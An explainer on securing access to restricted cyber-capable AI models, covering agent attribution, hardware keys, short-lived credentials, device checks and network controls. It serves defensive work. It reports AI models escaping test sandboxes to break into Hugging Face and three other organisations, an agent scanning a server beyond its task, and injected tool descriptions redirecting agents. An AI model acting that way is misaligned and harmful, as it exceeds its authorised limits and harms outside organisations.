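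For Codex, that account may belong to a real person. A company could link the nightly job to the analyst's own ChatGPT account, and the job's requests would then appear under her name although she had not made them. The records would look like per-user attribution but would be less accurate than those from a service account with a registered owner. OpenAI's API does not allow this kind of link, because a federated program there always acts as a service account.

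The system that runs the job usually has more detail. GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts automatically, includes the script's file path and a run number in the tokens it issues. These can help with auditing, according to OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for GitHub Actions*. If the company stores the run number with the provider's request ID, an investigator can trace a suspicious request to a particular run of a script, and then to the script's edit history.

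OpenAI also tells Daybreak customers to name, before their first workflow starts, the person who will run it and the person who will review it. The customer could record both names in a register alongside the service account. It needs to update the register whenever an owner changes jobs, or requests will be traced to someone who no longer looks after the script.

### Recording both the person and the agent

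An AI agent makes attribution harder than a fixed script does, because it chooses some of its own steps. If the analyst asks an agent to check the company's remote-access gateway, the agent might also scan a neighbouring firm's server. The log needs both names, because without the agent's it would suggest that the analyst chose the second target, and without hers it wouldn't show who set the agent to work.

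*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that agents often impersonate their users, for instance by working through a browser, in ways that outside services cannot detect. The problem stems from how programs get permission to act. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program act for a user without learning the user's password. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that when companies apply OAuth to agents without adapting it, the agent either reuses the person's token or uses a long-lived key with broad rights, and that both weaken accountability.

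Token exchange, an extension that predates today's agents, offers a better option. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues distinguish impersonation from delegation in *RFC 8693*. A program that impersonates the analyst receives a token that identifies only her, so the service receiving the token cannot tell the program from the analyst. With delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is acting for her.

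To get a delegated token, the program contacts an authorisation server, which issues tokens. It sends a subject token, which represents the person, and an actor token, which represents the program. If it sends only the subject token, the new token can at most allow impersonation. The new token contains labelled facts called claims, including `sub`, which identifies the person, and `act`, which identifies the program.

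Here is a sample token after the analyst's request has passed through two agents, one that plans the work and one that carries out tests:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.powerco.example",
  "aud": "https://testlab.powerco.example",
  "exp": 1796090700,
  "sub": "staff-4417",
  "scope": "scan:remote-gateway",
  "act": {
    "sub": "testing-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "planning-agent"
    }
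  }
}
```

The company's login server (`iss`) issued this token for use at its test lab (`aud`). The token expires (`exp`) at 02:05 UTC on 1 December 2026, and `scope` limits it to scanning one gateway. The two agents obtained it as follows:

1. The analyst signs in and gives the planning agent its task. The agent receives a token with her staff number as the subject.
2. The planning agent sends her token and its own to the authorisation server. The server returns a token that still has her as the subject and has the planning agent as the actor.
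3. The planning agent hands the work and the new token to the testing agent, which makes an exchange of its own. The server makes the testing agent the current actor and moves the planning agent one level deeper.
4. The testing agent presents the final token to the test lab, which can log all three identities.

The nested claims list the actors from most recent to earliest, but only as a history. Jones and colleagues require the receiving service to base its decision on the main claims and the current actor, and to ignore earlier actors. If the company discovers that an intruder has taken over the planning agent, the authorisation server has to refuse the exchange in step 3, because the test lab is not supposed to reject the token for that reason. The standard also defines a `may_act` claim, which states who may act for the subject. The server can check this claim before it issues a token.

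The history also tends to stop at the boundary between the company's systems and the model provider's. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's federation systems, the provider accepts the company's token and issues its own for a single account, regardless of how many agents the company's token listed. The company therefore has to keep its own record of the token exchanges or attach a user identifier to each model request.

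Some products identify the agent but not the person. Claude Tag, which was in public beta in late 2026, gives Claude a separate identity in each channel of the workplace chat service Slack. When Claude connects to a customer's Google Cloud systems, Anthropic includes the organisation and the channel's agent in the token. If 25 people use the channel, Google can't tell from those two names which person made a request, just as it couldn't if all 25 shared one key.

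### Weak links between agents

Recording a chain of agents does not ensure that each one had the right to do what it did. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) criticises token exchange because an agent can request and receive more rights than the agent before it had. Suppose the analyst can read reports and scan systems but lets the planning agent only read reports. The testing agent could still request permission to scan, and nothing in the token's structure would prevent the server from granting it.

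The paper proposes a rule to stop this. If K₁ is the set of rights the first party in the chain holds and K₂ the set it passes on, then K₂ must be a subset of K₁, and in general Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ. Rights can then only stay the same or shrink at each step. The criticism of the standard is fair, but a company can already enforce this rule because its authorisation server may refuse any exchange, though the company must configure the check itself.

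When a chain crosses from one company to another, the second company's software may misread it. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing specifications define no consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token, or to indicate what type of entity an actor is. The draft offers a common format, but it is one person's proposal, and that version was due to expire on 1 November 2026. *AI Identity* reports that a project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and industry guidance both treat the lack of a common format as an obstacle to adoption.

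*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that the person sign the delegation. Her signed token would refer to her identity token and the agent's, limit the task and set an expiry time. This is stronger evidence that she delegated something than an assertion from the company server. Her signature would show that she approved the task, but she might not have known that the agent would scan the neighbour's server.

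Signatures also help less if one agent in the middle of the chain is unreliable. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews a formal result that a single agent whose behaviour cannot be verified undermines verification for every agent after it. In the example, the testing agent might have a valid token and follow its instructions exactly, but those instructions came from the planning agent, which may be unreliable. The paper attributes part of the problem to models processing a user's instructions and the descriptions of their tools as the same kind of input. An attacker who put an instruction in a tool description might redirect the planning agent while its token remained valid.

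An October proposal, *Provable Authority* (2026), would check whether an agent still has its authority each time someone relies on it. The check would use the same organisational record that sets out what human staff may do, and the agent would then receive a credential that works once. If the analyst moved to the billing department, her agent would lose its authority at the next check. The scheme depends on an accurate record of who may authorise what, which a company that still lets 25 people share a key probably doesn't have.

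### Names, codes and privacy

Employees can reasonably object to having their names sent to a model provider. They did not choose the provider, and it would build up a record of who at a power company tests its defences and what each of them asked, which a thief could use to decide whom to target.

The usual reply is that the provider needs to tell users apart, not to know who they are. It can identify each person by a pseudonym, a fixed code that only the company can match to a name. If the requests under one code begin to look like an attack, the provider alerts the company, which looks up the employee. Jones and colleagues also advise putting as little personal data as possible in a token, and mention pseudonymous users as one way to do so.

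This works well for API traffic, though the choice of code matters. Anyone with a staff directory can undo an ordinary hash of an email address by hashing all 25 addresses and comparing the results, which takes less than a second. A random code with a private lookup table prevents this, as does a hash that mixes in a secret key. The company then has to protect the table or key and keep it for as long as anyone might need to investigate.

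Codes hide less about people who sign in under their own accounts, because the provider usually already has their work email addresses. A code must also stay constant to be useful. OpenAI's identifiers do not carry over between its APIs or sessions, so the company using them has to send the same one each time. If the analyst received a new code every morning, she would have more privacy, but the provider would see each day's requests as coming from a different user and could miss misuse spread over several weeks.

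Pseudonyms also require the provider to trust the customer. An impostor firm could invent 25 employees, or split one attacker's requests among 25 codes so that none stood out. Anthropic has a partial remedy for platforms that serve their own customers. The platform can create a profile for each customer with a hashed name and email address, though Anthropic's *User Profiles* states that Anthropic does not verify these details. The platform can also send the customer a link to Anthropic's verification portal, and the profile shows whether the customer has an active approval for cyber work. Anthropic's *Create User Profile* adds that the platform can attach the profile's ID to each request, so Anthropic can link the request to a customer it has checked without receiving the name again.

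## Signing in and issuing credentials that expire quickly

If a thief signs in as the electricity company's analyst, the log will wrongly name her. The developer and the company therefore need a sign-in that is hard to steal and credentials that expire quickly, so that stolen ones soon stop working.

Attackers often steal sign-ins by phishing, which means luring the victim to a fake copy of a real site. Codes sent by text message give little protection, because if the analyst types her password and code into the fake page, the attacker can enter both on the real site before the code expires. With phishing-resistant authentication, she has nothing to type, and cryptography ties each sign-in to the real site.

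### How a security key signs a challenge

A hardware security key is a small device that stores cryptographic keys and plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. Current devices generally follow the FIDO2 standards. *Web Authentication* (2026), from the web standards body W3C, defines the part of FIDO2 that websites use.

When the analyst registers her device with a service, the device creates a pair of keys for that service alone. The private key stays on the device. The service stores the public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. After that, she signs in as follows:

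1. She opens the sign-in page, and the service sends her browser a challenge, a fresh string of random bytes.
2. The browser notes the address of the site she is actually on and passes the request to the device.
3. The device looks for a key pair that belongs to that site. She touches the device to approve, and may also enter a PIN.
4. The device signs data that covers both the challenge and the site, and the browser sends the result to the service.
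5. The service checks that the challenge is the one it just sent, that the address is its own, and that the signature matches the stored public key.

Suppose a fake site fetches a real challenge from the genuine service and passes it on to the analyst. Even if she believes the site is real, the attacker gets no signature, because her browser reports the fake site's address and her device has no key pair for that address. WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in software, notes that the device will use a key pair only for the site recorded when the pair was created. Recording an old sign-in doesn't help the attacker either, because the next one will use a different challenge.

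The browser and the device enforce this restriction together, so it depends on the browser not being compromised. Malware that controls the browser could request a signature for the genuine site and wait for the analyst to touch her device.

A service can't tell from a public key whether the matching private key is stored in a tamper-resistant chip or an ordinary file. With attestation, the device also sends a signed statement of its make and model during registration, which the service can compare with a list of certified products. The service then knows what kind of device holds the key, but not who is using it, so a colleague who borrows the analyst's device and knows her PIN can still sign in as her.

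### OpenAI's rule for individuals

OpenAI checks attestation when an individual registers a key for Daybreak. Under the rules in force in late 2026, OpenAI requires at least one certified physical key whose private keys cannot leave the device. A passkey saved on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager does not count, although the user may keep one as a second way to sign in. Many password managers copy passkeys between a user's devices, so someone who takes over the password manager could get the passkey too, but they would have to steal the physical key itself.

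Individuals must also turn on the stricter account setting described in OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*. The setting disables passwords, codes sent by email or text, and account recovery by email. It also shortens sessions, so a stolen session is useful for less time.

The deadline for these requirements moved several times. The Next Web's *OpenAI now lets you lock your ChatGPT account with a hardware key* reported that members of Trusted Access for Cyber would have to turn on the setting by 1 June 2026. The setting by itself accepts passkeys stored in software. In July, Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that members would need a hardware key from 1 September. OpenAI's help page later gave existing members until 1 October.

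An attacker who cannot break the sign-in can try account recovery (the "forgot my password" route) instead. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys* notes that attackers often exploit recovery after taking over a victim's phone number or inbox. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Introduces Advanced Account Security* (2026) says they also commonly gain control of accounts by deceiving support workers. When Advanced Account Security is on, OpenAI's staff therefore cannot reset a password, add a sign-in method or switch off the setting for someone who has lost access.

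The user instead saves a set of single-use recovery keys in advance. After she enters one, OpenAI makes her wait 48 hours to complete the recovery. The delay presumably gives the real owner time to notice if someone else has started the process, but it is a long time for a researcher who loses her only hardware key on the first day of an incident. If she has also lost the recovery keys, she may never get the account back.

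Getting back into the account also doesn't guarantee that she keeps her access to Daybreak. Starting a recovery does not remove her approval, but OpenAI can withdraw it if the account no longer has a qualifying hardware key. She would then have to verify her identity again, and might not succeed. The simplest protection is to register a second hardware key and store it somewhere else. OpenAI and the manufacturer Yubico offered a pair for $68, less than half the retail price.

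Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* objects that hardware passkeys cost money to buy, ship and replace, may be unavailable in some countries, and can be awkward for people with limited dexterity or vision. It suggests securely synchronised software passkeys and continuous checks on the user's behaviour. The concern about access is fair, particularly for independent researchers abroad. But synchronising a passkey means copying it, which is the risk OpenAI wants to remove. The hardware requirement seems justified for an account that can run a model with relaxed safeguards, though OpenAI could do more for people who cannot buy or use the devices.

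The rule does not cover the electricity company's analyst, because Advanced Account Security is unavailable for enterprise-managed accounts and organisations go through a separate onboarding process. Under Anthropic's rules of 6 October 2026, organisations applying for the two higher tiers attest that they use phishing-resistant authentication. Defense Access asks for ordinary multi-factor authentication (at least two kinds of proof) until 15 December 2026, when it too will require the phishing-resistant kind. OpenAI can verify the model of a freelance researcher's key itself, while Anthropic relies on a company's declaration about how up to 75 red-team members sign in.

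A hardware key also protects only the sign-in, not the session token that the browser holds afterwards. Any service that keeps its users signed in has this weakness, although Forrester describes it as unique to OpenAI. Requiring users to touch the key for every request would reduce the risk, but it would also prevent the analyst's nightly script from running.

### Keys that programs hold

If her script uses an API key, a thief needs only a copy of it to get access. In February 2025 Microsoft described a group, Storm-2139, that had collected customers' credentials from public sources and used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. The group altered what the services would do and resold the access. The buyers used it to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft had sued members of the group in December 2024,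 alleging that they systematically stole API keys from several Microsoft customers.

The service lacked a control tying each key to the customer's own machines, so it accepted a stolen key from a stranger's computer. The group wanted images, but a stolen key to an approved cyber project could be resold in the same way.

A company can limit the damage by making its keys expire. According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, an administrator who creates a key in the console can choose a preset lifetime of 3 hours, 1 day, 7 days or 30 days. The administrator can also enter another period or choose "Never", unless the organisation has set a maximum. Nobody can change the expiry date afterwards or revive an expired key.

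Anthropic's older workspace keys belong to no one, and they keep working after their creator leaves the organisation. Its newer keys belong to a user or a service account and stop working when the organisation removes that identity.

Anthropic restricts these choices for the Cyber Verification Program. It already bans API keys in the two higher tiers and will extend the ban to Defense Access on 15 December 2026. Until then, an approved Defense workspace may use API keys only if they expire within seven days.

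The same rules require applicants for the higher tiers to attest that they replace their API keys at least every seven days. This is hard to reconcile with the ban, because an applicant without keys would have none to replace. The attestation most likely covers the whole organisation, including its other workspaces and any access through cloud platforms, while the ban applies to approved workspaces in the console, but Anthropic does not say so. A company that stops using API keys altogether would meet both requirements.

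Replacing keys regularly is less secure than making them expire, because a key without an expiry date keeps working until someone deletes it. A company that created a new key every Monday and forgot to delete the old ones would have 52 working keys after a year.

### Exchanging one identity for another

Workload identity federation is the alternative to a stored key. It relies on an identity provider, a system that already confirms the identity of the company's programs, such as its cloud platform. An administrator tells Anthropic which provider to trust and creates a service account for the script, then writes a rule stating which of those programs may act as that account.

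At two in the morning, according to Anthropic, the following happens:

1. The cloud platform gives the script a signed identity token, which names the program and expires soon.
2. The script sends this token to Anthropic, along with the number of the rule it wants to use.
3. Anthropic checks the signature against the platform's public keys and compares the details in the token with the rule.
4. If everything matches, Anthropic returns an access token of its own for the service account.
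5. The script attaches the access token to each request. Before it expires, Anthropic's software library repeats the exchange with a new identity token.

The rule sets the access token's lifetime, which can be anything from 60 seconds to 24 hours. The default is one hour, although Anthropic's setup wizard fills in ten minutes. The lifetime also depends on how long the identity token had left. If *R* is the lifetime in the rule and *J* is the time remaining on the identity token, the access token lasts

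L = max(60 seconds, min(R, 2J)).

If the rule sets a one-hour lifetime and the identity token has 10 minutes left, the access token lasts 20 minutes. This prevents Anthropic's access token from staying valid long after the identity token expires.

A thief could also steal an identity token and exchange it. According to Anthropic's *WIF reference*, Anthropic by default accepts an identity token only once if it has a unique ID. A thief who copies a used token therefore can't exchange it. If the thief uses the token first, the script's own exchange fails, and the console records the reason. That record could alert the company to the theft, but a badly written script that sends the same token twice produces the same error, so someone has to investigate.

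OpenAI offers a similar exchange. Its API also accepts a certificate, a signed file that links a public key to a named program, as proof of identity. According to OpenAI's *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates*, the resulting access token lasts at most one hour, or less if the certificate expires sooner.

Federation is optional for many OpenAI customers. In late 2026, OpenAI still told Daybreak API customers to use a key from the approved project, though GPT-6 Cyber also requires a list of allowed network addresses. OpenAI's published rules are stricter than Anthropic's about how individuals sign in but more permissive about the keys that programs use.

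### How long a thief can use a stolen credential

Suppose a thief copies a credential without anyone noticing, and the theft is equally likely at any moment in the credential's lifetime *T*. On average, the credential will remain valid for another *T*/2.

| Credential | Full lifetime | Average time left when stolen | Most a thief could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key with a 30-day expiry | 720 hours | 360 hours | 720 hours |
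| API key with a seven-day expiry | 168 hours | 84 hours | 168 hours |
| Access token with Anthropic's longest lifetime | 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Access token with the default lifetime | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Access token with the wizard's lifetime | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |

A thief can therefore use a stolen default token for an average of 30 minutes, compared with 84 hours for a seven-day key, which is 168 times as long. Anthropic's library replaces each token two minutes before it expires, so the average for a token in constant use is nearer 31 minutes. An automated attacker can still send many requests in that time, but 84 hours would cover a whole weekend.

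Real thefts don't happen at random moments. If an engineer pastes a new key into a public file and a thief's software finds it within minutes, the thief can use it for almost the full seven days. A key found in last month's backup has already expired. The averages are good for comparing credentials, but a company planning for a bad case should use the last column.

All of these figures assume that the thief has only the credential. If the thief can also renew it, the lifetime of each token hardly matters. Suppose an intruder takes control of the server that runs the nightly script, and the company takes five days (120 hours) to remove them. During that time, the intruder can get a new access token whenever the old one expires. With one-hour tokens, unauthorised use can last up to 121 hours, because the last token may have a full hour left. Ten-minute tokens shorten that by only 50 minutes.

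Short lifetimes still help after the intruder has gone. If the server had held a seven-day key, the intruder might have copied a fresh one just before losing access and used it for another 168 hours, for a total of 288, unless the company cancelled it.

A thief can sometimes renew stolen access without controlling a server. When a person signs in through Anthropic's command-line tool, the tool stores an access token and a refresh token in a file on the computer. The refresh token is used to obtain new access tokens. The tool restricts the file to the user's own account, but malware running under that account can read it. A thief with both tokens can get new access tokens after the first one expires. Federated programs that connect to OpenAI get no refresh token and have to present a valid outside identity for each new access token.

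The outside identity may itself depend on a long-lived secret. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* says there are "no static Anthropic credentials to create, rotate, or leak". That is true, but a customer might still keep a permanent password for its cloud platform in a script. Anyone who finds the password could have the platform issue identity tokens and exchange them for access to the model. Anthropic's documentation warns about this. Before relying on a one-hour limit, a customer should trace the chain back to its first credential and check how long that one lasts.

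### Tokens that need a second secret

Expiry limits how long a stolen token works. A thief can't use a sender-constrained token without the rightful holder's secret key.

*RFC 9449* describes a way to tie a token to the program that requested it, called DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession". An analyst's program creates a key pair and signs a short statement when it asks for a token. The server that issues the token records the matching public key. The program must then sign a new statement for every request, covering the request's address and type, the time, a unique ID and a hash of the token. The receiving service checks the signature against the recorded key, so someone who finds the token in a log file cannot use it without the private key.

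*RFC 8705* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) ties the token to a certificate instead. In an ordinary encrypted web connection, only the website presents a certificate, but under mutual TLS the program also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key. The service then accepts the token only if it is tied to that program's certificate.

Even with these methods, malware on the analyst's computer can use her program to sign requests, though it may be unable to copy a well-protected private key. In the equivalent case of malicious code inside a web page, Fett and colleagues conclude that there is probably no feasible defence at that level except keeping the code out. Such code could also sign statements dated in the future and send them to the attacker with the token. The service can prevent this by requiring each statement to include an unpredictable value that it has just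 supplied, but that step is optional.

Even so, a bound token combined with the unpredictable value forces an attacker to keep control of the victim's machine, where security software has more chances to detect the intrusion. With a bearer token, the attacker can break in once, copy the token and work from anywhere. The protection from binding therefore depends heavily on the health of the user's machine.

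Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's federation issues tokens of this kind. Anthropic states that the type of its access token is always "Bearer", and OpenAI states that its certificate-based token does not use DPoP and is not bound to the certificate. An hour-long token from either company is therefore still a bearer token with a shorter lifetime.

OpenAI offers customers a partial substitute for short-lived credentials. OpenAI's *Mutual TLS* explains that an organisation can require every API request to come with an accepted certificate as well as the usual key or token. A stolen key is then useless by itself, even if it never expires.

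However, the certificate can be different from the one the program used to get its token. Suppose the electricity company runs its nightly check on one server and a customer-service chatbot on another, and its settings accept both servers' certificates. A thief who stole a token from the first server and a private key from the second could use them together. The company can reduce this risk with a filter that accepts only certificates with particular names. OpenAI does not check lists of cancelled certificates, so the company also has to plan how to block a stolen one.

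For keys like those Storm-2139 used, requiring a certificate as well would probably have helped more than a seven-day expiry. A thief who finds a key in public can use it at once, so expiry still leaves days of access. A certificate requirement would stop the thief immediately, provided the private key wasn't published in the same place.

### The cost to automated work

If the electricity company has 20 scripts, each with its own key that expires weekly, someone has to replace 1,040 keys a year. Anthropic emails the creator of a seven-day key one day before it expires and sends no warning for keys with shorter lives. If the creator is on holiday, the script stops working. The company could automate the replacements, but the program that does this would be an attractive target for attackers because it can write new keys into all 20 scripts.

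Federation removes that chore, but it takes more work to set up and adds a dependency on the identity provider. Anthropic's library first tries to renew a token two minutes before it expires. If that fails, the library keeps using the old token, but a failure in the last 30 seconds produces an error. An identity provider that goes down just as the first renewal is due therefore has about 90 seconds to recover before the job is interrupted.

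Tokens with shorter lifetimes must be renewed more often. A script that runs all day renews one-hour tokens about 25 times and ten-minute tokens 180 times. The shorter lifetime reduces the time a thief can use a stolen token by 25 minutes on average. That may justify the extra renewals for a workspace with offensive capabilities, but a company with an unreliable identity provider could reasonably keep the one-hour default to avoid failed renewals.

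Switching from API keys to federation can also fail without anyone noticing. If an old key is still in a script's settings, Anthropic's library uses it instead of federation. The script runs as usual, so the company may believe it has stopped using keys when it hasn't. Anthropic advises customers to set up federation alongside the key, remove the key from every place that supplies it, confirm that the script now uses federation, and then delete the key. OpenAI's Codex uses federation when it finds both a key and federation settings.

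For a company that already runs its scripts on a cloud platform, federation looks clearly better than weekly keys, which take continual work and remain usable for 84 hours on average after being stolen. The change is harder for an independent researcher who runs a script on her own laptop, because an ordinary laptop has no identity provider to issue it tokens. Anthropic lets individuals use Defense Access through its API, so the end of API keys on 15 December affects her too. She could move the script to a service such as GitHub Actions, which issues identity tokens, but she would have to run her security work, and perhaps keep details of unpatched flaws, on someone else's computers.

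## Checking the device and the network

A hardware key and a short-lived token can both work as designed even when an attacker controls the laptop. The electricity company can therefore check its analyst's laptop as well as her identity, and accept requests only from approved networks. When she runs an AI agent, the company also needs to control where the agent can connect.

### What a posture check reads

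Device posture is the security state of the device asking for access. A typical check covers these points:

| Reading | What the company wants to find | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The device is in the company's inventory | A stranger's laptop with a stolen sign-in |
| Management | The company sets and enforces its settings centrally | A user who switches protections off |
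| Disk encryption | On | A thief who reads tokens from a stolen laptop's disk |
| Patch level | Recent security updates installed | Attacks through flaws that already have a fix |
| Malware protection | Running and up to date | Common malicious software |
| Secure boot | The device starts only software with a trusted signature | Malware that loads before the operating system |

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* describes how such readings are used to decide access. Software on the laptop sends them to a monitoring system. When the analyst asks for access, a "policy engine" uses the readings, her identity and the company's rules to decide whether to grant it. A "policy administrator" carries out the decision, and an "enforcement point" between her and the service opens or closes the connection.

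The company can put the enforcement point directly in front of its own payroll server, but not in front of Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers, so it has to enforce its rules before requests reach them. One option is single sign-on, in which staff enter outside services through the company's own sign-in system. That system can refuse a laptop that fails its checks, but it checks only when someone signs in. The other option is to send all model traffic through a gateway that the company runs, which can check the laptop's latest readings at every request.

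### Evidence from software and from hardware

Management software on the laptop relies on the operating system, so malware with full control of the system could make the software report that everything is fine. Device attestation is harder to fake because it is signed evidence from hardware about what the device is or what state it is in.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, separates three roles. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares the evidence with known good values and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to decide what to allow. In the electricity company, the laptop would be the attester, the device-management service the verifier and the gateway the relying party. The verifier also needs a basis for trusting the laptop's signature, usually the manufacturer's assurance that the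 signing key sits inside the hardware.

The evidence builds up in layers as the laptop starts:

1. Code in read-only memory, which malware cannot easily change, measures the next program, the bootloader, before running it. A measurement is typically a hash of the program.
2. The bootloader measures the kernel, the core of the operating system, before running that.
3. The device signs the measurements and sends them to the verifier.

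If malware has altered the kernel, the second measurement no longer matches the known good value. The altered kernel cannot hide the change by rewriting the measurement, as long as the earlier layers signed it or stored it where later layers cannot change it.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to deliver the result. In the background-check model, the laptop gives its evidence to the gateway, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for an answer. In the passport model, the laptop gets a signed result from the verifier and presents it wherever it needs access. The passport model would suit hosted AI because Anthropic or OpenAI would need to trust only the customer's verifier and would not have to interpret evidence from every make of laptop. It could also protect privacy, because raw evidence can show an attacker which vulnerable version of a program a laptop runs, while a result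 can be as short as "compliant". Neither company asks customers for such a result in its published rules.

### The same laptop at nine and at eleven

Suppose the electricity company checks laptops every hour. The analyst turns hers on at 8:50 and opens the model at 9:00. At 10:10 she opens an infected file, and the malware in it shuts down the laptop's protection software.

| Reading | 9:00 | 11:00 |
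|---|---|---|
| In the inventory and managed | Yes | Yes |
| Disk encryption | On | On |
| Patches | Current | Current |
| Boot measurements, signed by hardware | Match | Match |
| Malware protection, reported by software | Running | Stopped |
| Decision | Allow | Refuse and close the connection |

The hardware evidence is still clean at 11:00 because it describes how the laptop started at 8:50. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a device may sign values long after producing them. The verifier can send a random number for the laptop to include in its signed evidence. This proves that the signature is new, but the laptop may not have measured anything since 8:50.

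The software report revealed the problem, though more careful malware could have faked it. Software can observe a running system closely, but an attacker who controls it can make it send false reports. Boot measurements are hard to forge but soon go out of date. A company guarding a restricted model therefore has good reason to use both.

If the company had checked only at sign-in and allowed an eight-hour session, the malware could have used the model until 17:00, for six hours and 50 minutes. The hourly check cut that to 50 minutes. In general, if checks come every *I* minutes and a refusal takes effect after *D* minutes, an unhealthy laptop can keep using the model for up to *I* + *D* minutes, or *I*/2 + *D* on average.

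At a gateway, *D* can be close to zero. With single sign-on alone, it may be hours, because the company's refusal takes effect only at the next sign-in and the provider's session continues until then. NIST therefore says devices should be evaluated throughout the session. Even then, a laptop can become infected just after it passes a check.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If the protection software is restarting for an update when a check runs at 11:00, the analyst could lose access to the model during an incident. The company could give her a few days to install a patch but only a minute or two to restore malware protection. Malware analysts may switch protection off on a test machine to watch a sample run. That machine should fail the check, so they need a separate laptop that passes in order to use the model.

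### What the two programs require

Anthropic and OpenAI set different rules, and neither applies them to everyone:

| Program (late 2026) | Device rule | Network rule | Who can tell whether it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense | None listed | None listed | – |
| Anthropic Red Team | Organisation-controlled devices | Outbound network controls | The customer |
| Anthropic Specialized | The same, plus managed devices with malware protection | Outbound network controls | The customer |
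| Daybreak Blue, individuals | None listed for the computer | None listed | – |
| GPT-6 Cyber through the API | None listed | An allowlist of network addresses, by default | OpenAI, at each request |

Anthropic lists organisation-controlled and managed devices separately, so a laptop that the company owns but does not manage centrally might be enough for the Red Team tier. Anyone an administrator adds later must also meet the tier's security requirements. But Anthropic relies on the customer's own statement that it follows all the device and outbound rules, which is weak evidence. The automatic checks described in Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* apply to workspaces in the console, which cannot detect whether an employee's disk is encrypted.

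With single sign-on, the customer runs the sign-in system, but the provider can see whether users arrive through it. Anthropic has Specialized applicants attest to using it, and OpenAI tells customers to enforce it in every organisation or workspace where they use Daybreak Red.

OpenAI can enforce its allowlist on its own because every request arrives from an IP address. According to OpenAI's *IP allowlist*, the API checks the address that reaches OpenAI, after any VPN (an encrypted tunnel into the user's company network) or proxy has replaced the laptop's own. OpenAI therefore learns where the request left the network, but nothing about the laptop that sent it.

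The rule that a provider can enforce reveals little about the laptop, so catching an infected laptop depends on rules the customer enforces. A customer can combine the two kinds of rule. If the electricity company allowlists only its gateway's address, every API request has to pass through the gateway, which can refuse an unhealthy laptop. Neither a thief who copies the API key nor an employee trying to save time can bypass the gateway.

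The list holds up to 50 entries, each a single address or a range. Fifty ranges of 256 addresses would admit 12,800 addresses, which would barely restrict access. A project can have its own list, which replaces the organisation's list instead of adding to it. The company can therefore give its cyber project a single permitted address while other projects keep more. But if the company later tightens the organisation's list, the project's list stays the same. Changes can take up to 15 minutes to apply.

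The API list does not cover sign-in or OpenAI's developer website, where organisation owners edit the list, so an owner's account needs at least as much protection as the API keys. People can also use GPT-6 Cyber in Codex by signing in with a ChatGPT account, and the published allowlist requirement refers only to API access. OpenAI's *IP allowlisting for ChatGPT* describes a separate list for company workspaces, which is optional and off by default. When that list is on, someone at a blocked address can still sign in but cannot load new data.

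Anthropic offers a similar control, IP allowlisting, to Enterprise customers, though the Cyber Verification Program does not list it as a requirement. Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* states that Anthropic checks the IP address of every authenticated request. The customer cannot edit the allowlist directly and has to send its addresses to Anthropic staff.

An allowlist keeps outsiders away from the company's account, but it doesn't stop an employee from using a different account at work. The analyst might have individual approval for Defense Access, and anything she did with it would be missing from the company's records. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes a remedy in which the company's proxy adds a label to each request to Claude, and Anthropic blocks any account outside the organisations the company allows.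 This works only for traffic that passes through the proxy.

### Limiting where an agent can connect

Outbound network controls restrict the connections that leave a machine. They matter most for an agent, which may write a program, run it and act on the result before anyone reads the code. The agent may misread or disregard an instruction to stay within the test, but a firewall blocks prohibited connections regardless of the agent's reasoning.

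The usual approach is to block all network traffic except on the few routes that the task requires. For example, if the analyst's agent is testing a lab copy of the remote-access gateway, it needs to reach that copy and the provider's API. If it tries to scan a neighbouring firm's network, the firewall drops the connection and alerts the security team.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is the best-known case for controlling outbound network access, and it also shows how such controls can fail. OpenAI (2026) stated that the test environment gave its models no direct internet access, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program for storing software packages.

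Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared this with an incident that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access, affecting three organisations. The tests ran in an outside evaluator's environment, and the prompts described the models as having no internet access. A configuration error had left the machines online, and neither Anthropic nor the evaluator knew. Unlike in OpenAI's case, there was no barrier for an attacker to defeat.

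Someone could have found Anthropic's error by trying to open an outside website from a test machine. OpenAI now advises Daybreak customers to test their sandbox boundaries regularly and to run security work without access to sensitive production systems or the open internet. It does not make this a condition of access, so its published rules are weaker on this point than Anthropic's, which at least require higher-tier customers to attest to outbound controls.

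Both incidents also went unnoticed for too long. According to Lowenstein Sandler, OpenAI took roughly a week to trace the activity to its own test, by which time Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April. An alert on any connection from a machine that was supposed to be offline might have shortened these delays considerably.

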